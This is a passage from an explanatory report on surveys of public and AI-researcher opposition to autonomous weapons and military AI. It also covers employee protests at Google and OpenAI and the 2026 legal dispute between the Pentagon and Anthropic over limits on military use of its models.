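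The wording may be part of the explanation. The item describes a defence system, and "enemy units" could be tanks or drones with nobody inside. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an attacking weapon would have drawn more principled opposition. The averages also leave out people who said they could not assess the uses. In France 28.5% could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6% in China, and people with stronger principled objections were more likely to be in this group. The ratings therefore probably overstate support somewhat.

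But people can also easily agree with a principle when nothing is at stake. In March 2026 the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 2,200 American adults for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants safeguards on AI. In *New Poll*, Rocco (2026) reported that 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgement and not be left entirely to AI. The Pentagon was then in a public dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its model for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance at home. The result shows broad support for some human role but not for any particular rule, since even a defender of the Pentagon's directive, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", could have agreed.

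Jungherr and colleagues also measured principled opposition by combining the statement about life and death with two others, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms and that using them is morally unacceptable. This measure was almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together. People who scored higher on it tended to rate the autonomous weapon lower, but this link was about a quarter as strong as the link between those ratings and a belief that AI benefits society (standardised coefficients of −0.17 and 0.74). More hawkish people were also more favourable to military AI.

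These results suggest that opposition to autonomous weapons does not extend much to other military uses of AI. They are weaker evidence about how many people object on principle. The teacher could agree as readily as the nurse that the weapons are morally unacceptable, because respondents don't have to give a reason. Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a survey, which can hide a negative relationship between two sets of answers. This tendency might help explain the odd finding that people who saw more risks in AI were slightly more favourable to its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest instead that these people may fear falling behind an adversary, or may see AI as powerful. A survey taken at one time cannot show which explanation is right.

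### How opposition can be moral and still change

Opposition can shift a lot between scenarios even when most opponents hold a moral conviction. Suppose 100 people oppose autonomous weapons: 30 reason like the nurse, 45 like the teacher, 15 like the engineer and 10 like the shopkeeper. The first two groups, 75 people in all, would tell a survey that they see the matter as one of right and wrong. If all 100 then read and believe that the weapons kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, the 45 who think like the teacher lose their reason for opposing the weapons. If they switch sides, nearly half the group will have changed its mind without anyone giving up a moral conviction.

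Someone may also believe both that machines should not kill and that armies must spare civilians, and a scenario can force a choice between the two. A respondent who chooses the safer drone has put sparing civilians first in that case, but may still sincerely believe that machines should not kill.

The kind of benefit may matter as well as its size. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports that in Horowitz's 2016 experiment, support rose from 41% for attacking weapons that were no more effective than the alternatives to 61% for more effective weapons that protected American troops. The shift in Rosendorf's experiment was more than twice as large, perhaps because the benefit in his scenario was fewer civilian deaths. The comparison is rough, since Horowitz asked about approval and Rosendorf made people choose between two weapons.

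Research on other weapons also suggests that people can be averse to a type of weapon even when they care about results. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) asked 1,046 American adults to judge pairs of imaginary strikes on a munitions factory. They randomly varied the weapon, the target country, the chance of success and the number of deaths. Casualties had the strongest influence, but people still preferred some weapons to others when casualties and the chance of success were the same. When a nuclear strike was likely to succeed and a non-nuclear one had lower odds, 76% chose the non-nuclear strike. None of the six weapon types was autonomous, but researchers could add autonomous and remotely piloted drones to such an experiment to estimate how many extra deaths people would accept to keep a human in charge.

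Even that would not show how the public would react in a war. Respondents in these experiments are told the error rates as facts. In practice, the figures would come from an army or a manufacturer, and critics would dispute them. A single accident could also outweigh good statistics, since psychologists have found that people tolerate human errors more readily than machine errors.

Horowitz and Maxey's theory is about whether attitudes are stable, which one answer to one scenario cannot show. Researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly to find out. Rosendorf's respondents also could not refuse both drones, so someone who picked the autonomous one as the lesser evil may still want a treaty that bans it.

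## Which military work do AI researchers oppose, and what would they do about it?

Unlike voters, the people who build military AI can refuse to work on it. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses computer vision to detect and classify objects, and Google decided not to renew its contract. The following year Horowitz and five colleagues asked AI researchers which military work they opposed and what they would do if their employer took it on.

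Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) published the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In September and October 2019 they emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two largest general conferences on machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from data). Of these, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Their answers reflect opinion three years before ChatGPT was released and more than two years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

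### Weapons, surveillance and logistics

Each respondent saw two of three kinds of work, chosen at random, and said whether they supported or opposed researchers in their country doing it. The first was developing lethal autonomous weapons, defined much as the Pentagon defines them, for the country's military. The second was developing surveillance technology to help intelligence agencies analyse images, video, sound and text. The third was developing logistics software to improve how the military stores, buys and transports things such as weapons and food. The scale ran from −2 ("strongly oppose") to 2 ("strongly support").

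| Kind of work | Average | Strongly opposed | Opposed in total | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% | 74% | 7% |
| Surveillance | −0.3 | 20% | 41% | 28% |
| Logistics | 0.5 | 6% | 14% | 44% |

Only one in seven of these researchers opposed logistics work, so few objected to the military as such. Americans in the 2026 survey by Jungherr and colleagues likewise rated an autonomous weapon lowest and a supply task highest.

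People who took their first degree in China opposed weapons work less strongly (−0.89) than those who took it in Europe (−1.46), although only 41 people in the Chinese group answered this question. Academics made up 80% of respondents, compared with 68% of a sample of people who had not replied, but this is less of a concern because academics and industry researchers gave almost identical answers on weapons. Respondents were also more likely to be PhD students, and their papers had fewer citations. The survey covered many other subjects, including forecasts of AI progress, so strong feelings about the military probably did not decide who took part.

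Zhang and colleagues' question mentioned no mission, rival or error rate, so it resembles the baseline condition in Horowitz's 2016 experiment. Machine learning researchers are less likely than the public to invent an opinion about autonomous systems on the spot, but nobody tested whether a promise to save soldiers or civilians would have changed their minds. Zhang and colleagues also didn't ask why people opposed the weapons, so some of the 74% may have had a moral objection and others may have thought the technology would fail. A researcher could also oppose colleagues working on such weapons without wanting a treaty against them, or want a treaty without opposing their colleagues' work.

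### Resigning, or threatening to

People who opposed a kind of work were then asked which actions on a list, if any, they would take if their own organisation had decided to do this research. They could choose as many as they liked.

The most quoted results are that 42% of those who opposed weapons work would resign or threaten to resign, and that 31% of researchers would. Both figures describe the same people. The question about weapons went to 306 respondents, of whom 178 were strongly opposed and 48 somewhat opposed, or about 74% in all. About 95 people said they would resign or threaten to, which is 42% of the 226 opponents and 31% of all 306 respondents.

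Less drastic actions were more popular. Of those who opposed the weapons work, 75% would avoid working on the project, 69% would raise their concerns with a superior and 61% would sign a petition. A third of them, or 25% of everyone who answered about weapons, would speak out publicly to the media or online. Fewer than 1% of opponents would do nothing. Of all respondents, 11% would resign or threaten to resign over surveillance work, and about 2% would over logistics.

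At most 31% said they would actually resign, because "resign or threaten to resign" was a single option. Threatening to resign is much easier than resigning, and a person can do it privately and then stay. Saying in a survey that you would do either is easier still. The situation was also remote for many respondents, because a third were PhD students, and a university department is less likely than a defence contractor to start building weapons.

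Even if everyone did as they said, an employer might not have to give up the weapons project. In a laboratory of 100 people like these respondents, about 55 would avoid the project. The other 45 had not said they would, including seven who favoured such work, and a weapons team might need only ten people. The greater danger to the employer is that some of the 31 might resign from other projects, where their skills would be hard to replace. Resignations are therefore a stronger constraint on a company that mostly sells civilian products than on a defence firm, whose staff knew what they were joining.

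### Whom researchers trust

Zhang and colleagues also asked how much respondents trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public's interest, from 0 ("no trust at all") to 3 ("a great deal of trust"). They compared the answers with those from a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults.

Researchers working in the United States gave the US military an average rating of 0.73, less than half the public's 1.56. Only 56 researchers rated it, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Nationality may explain some of the gap, since many researchers in America come from abroad. Those who took their first degree in the United States gave the military 0.92, though there were only 17 of them. The questions also differed slightly. The public rated its confidence in the military to develop AI, while researchers rated theirs in the military to shape AI's development and use.

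The pattern was reversed for the United Nations: researchers gave it 1.74 and the American public 1.06. The two groups differed much more in whom they trusted than in their support for international rules on autonomous weapons, such as those under discussion at the CCW. When both rated the importance of developing treaties to prevent the misuse of these weapons, again out of 3, the researchers averaged 2.47 and the public 2.58.

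### Project Maven and the view from industry

Zhang and colleagues also asked about Google's withdrawal from Project Maven. Of those who saw the question, 38% strongly supported the decision, 21% somewhat supported it and 9% opposed it. Respondents read that some employees had "voiced ethical concerns" but were given none of the Pentagon's reasons for wanting the technology, which probably raised support for the decision a little. Still, Maven was not an autonomous weapon, so the result suggests that many researchers were also uneasy about software that might help people choose targets.

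A survey of company employees found less hostility. Between March and May 2020, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies. Of those who responded, 38% felt positive about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding, nearly 40% felt neutral and under a quarter felt negative. Two respondents' reasons for and against Pentagon work gave the report its title, *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*.

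In one experiment in the survey, people read about one of several contracts that their employer might bid for. 86% were willing to work on predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, compared with 42% for giving American soldiers augmented-reality headsets for combat. Avoiding the project was the most common response to the battlefield contracts. Resigning, protesting in public and speaking out in public were among the least common responses overall.

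These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, because a headset is not an autonomous weapon and "an AI project" could be almost anything. They are much less reliable, though. Only 160 people replied, a response rate of 4%, and just 19 of them read about the American headset contract, so the 42% represents eight people. Removing references to national security from the invitation made no clear difference to the response rate, which is some evidence that the subject did not put people off replying. CSET later compared the results with another survey of technology workers and found that most respondents to both surveys were willing to do Pentagon work.

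In the survey by Aiken and colleagues, 40% of those who felt positive about Pentagon work said a greater threat from foreign adversaries would make them more willing to do it. Only 9% of those who felt negative (three of 33) said the same. Brookings had found that mentioning adversaries' weapons programmes raised public support considerably, so sceptical engineers may be harder to win over this way than the public. But 45% of the negative group would be more willing if the work were administrative or had no combat use.

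### Pledges and protests since 2019

No later survey seems to repeat the 2019 questions to AI researchers. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) provides the nearest recent evidence, and reports interviews with AI firms about Pentagon contracts. No interviewee called the ethics of military use an absolute "deal breaker". Most said they would be comfortable with a contract that could have lethal effects, although several from start-ups would not supply technology for lethal purposes even under human control. The interviewees were describing their firms' positions, which may differ from their researchers' views.

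Companies have moved closer to the military. Google promised after the Maven protests in 2018 not to use AI for weapons, but removed that promise from its AI principles in February 2025 (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). It referred reporters to a blog post arguing that democracies should lead in AI. DevX reported that several employees expressed concern, a milder reaction than in 2018. Horowitz wrote at the time that the change reflected AI's growing importance for the military, progress in responsible AI and closer ties between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon.

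The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was a harder test. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted assurances that they would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline, but Anthropic did not give in. On March 4, 2026, the Pentagon formally notified the company that it was a supply chain risk. Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* calls this unprecedented for an American firm. The label restricts the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their Pentagon work.

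Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company and called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. In November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

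Anthropic's own employees supported the refusal, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) suggested that it might help the company recruit idealistic engineers. Researchers' views can constrain military AI in this way without open protest, since a company competing for scarce staff may set limits before anyone threatens to leave. Aiken and colleagues (2020) similarly found that when concerns about the Pentagon had affected respondents' past decisions, they had most often affected the choice of an employer or a project.

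Employees of Anthropic's rivals Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to refuse the same two uses. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures in late February, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported nearly a thousand. More than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote separately to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, according to The Decoder. Employees of both companies also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in March that at least one person, hardware and robotics lead Caitlin Kalinowski, had left OpenAI over the controversy.

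The letters did not stop the companies from working with the Pentagon. Google went ahead with a deal, and about a thousand people signed a letter of protest to its management. According to a May article in Fortune (2026), protest had become harder partly because Google, after Maven, had closed the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that employees had used to organise.

One prominent departure and about a thousand signatures seem a weak response, given that 31% of respondents in 2019 said they would resign or threaten to. The situations are not fully comparable, because respondents were imagining that their organisation had decided to research autonomous weapons, which neither Google nor OpenAI had announced. The signatories also included people who were not AI researchers, and nobody knows how many others privately threatened to leave.

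In 2019, the most popular form of refusal was to avoid working on the weapons project, which three quarters of opponents said they would do. Engineers can do this when a company has a separate team for a contract like Maven. It is much harder now that the military also buys access to general-purpose models, because everyone who improves such a model contributes to all its uses. An engineer who objects must then persuade the company to restrict military uses of the model, or leave.

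Even a successful protest may change only who does the work. Project Maven continued without Google, and Horowitz now cites the Maven Smart System as an example of a dashboard that can recommend courses of action to commanders.

### Horowitz on Anthropic and the Pentagon

In a March 2026 interview with Jordan Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz called the dispute "needless". He thought Anthropic was probably right that large language models are not ready to run autonomous weapons, but said the Pentagon was not using them this way or proposing to. He objected to Anthropic's phrase "fully autonomous weapons" because "nobody knows what they mean" and because since the 1980s armed forces have had weapons that can pick their own targets.

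Other accounts make the disagreement look less hypothetical. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it followed a debate about using AI in Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. In Small Wars Journal's *What's behind the Anthropic-Pentagon dispute?* (2026), Vanessa Vos, a researcher at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, said the Pentagon wanted to extend AI to tasks such as selecting and engaging targets with drones. Both accounts suggest that Anthropic had reason to settle the terms early, though neither shows that the Pentagon had asked for a weapon run by Claude.

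Horowitz also separated moral objections to the weapons from doubts about whether they would work, much as he and Maxey do in their research. He read Anthropic's objection as mainly about whether they would work, since the company had said that autonomous weapons could make sense once the technology was good enough. He does not find the ethical case against a weapon very persuasive if the weapon hits its target more reliably than a tired 18-year-old and a human remains responsible for using it. He worries more about senior leaders who know little about AI and trust its recommendations too much.

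This argument assumes that the Pentagon will follow the law and its own rules. When Schneider questioned that assumption, Horowitz replied that anyone who rejects it has reason to refuse all business with the Pentagon rather than single out autonomous weapons. His reply is logically sound, but a company that is unsure whether to trust a customer often sells to it anyway and restricts the riskiest uses in the contract. Horowitz told *The Atlantic* that the dispute came down to a lack of trust on both sides, a comment reproduced in Salisbury CND's *PWH Faculty Director Michael C. Horowitz In the News* (2026). His survey had found the same distrust among American researchers seven years earlier.
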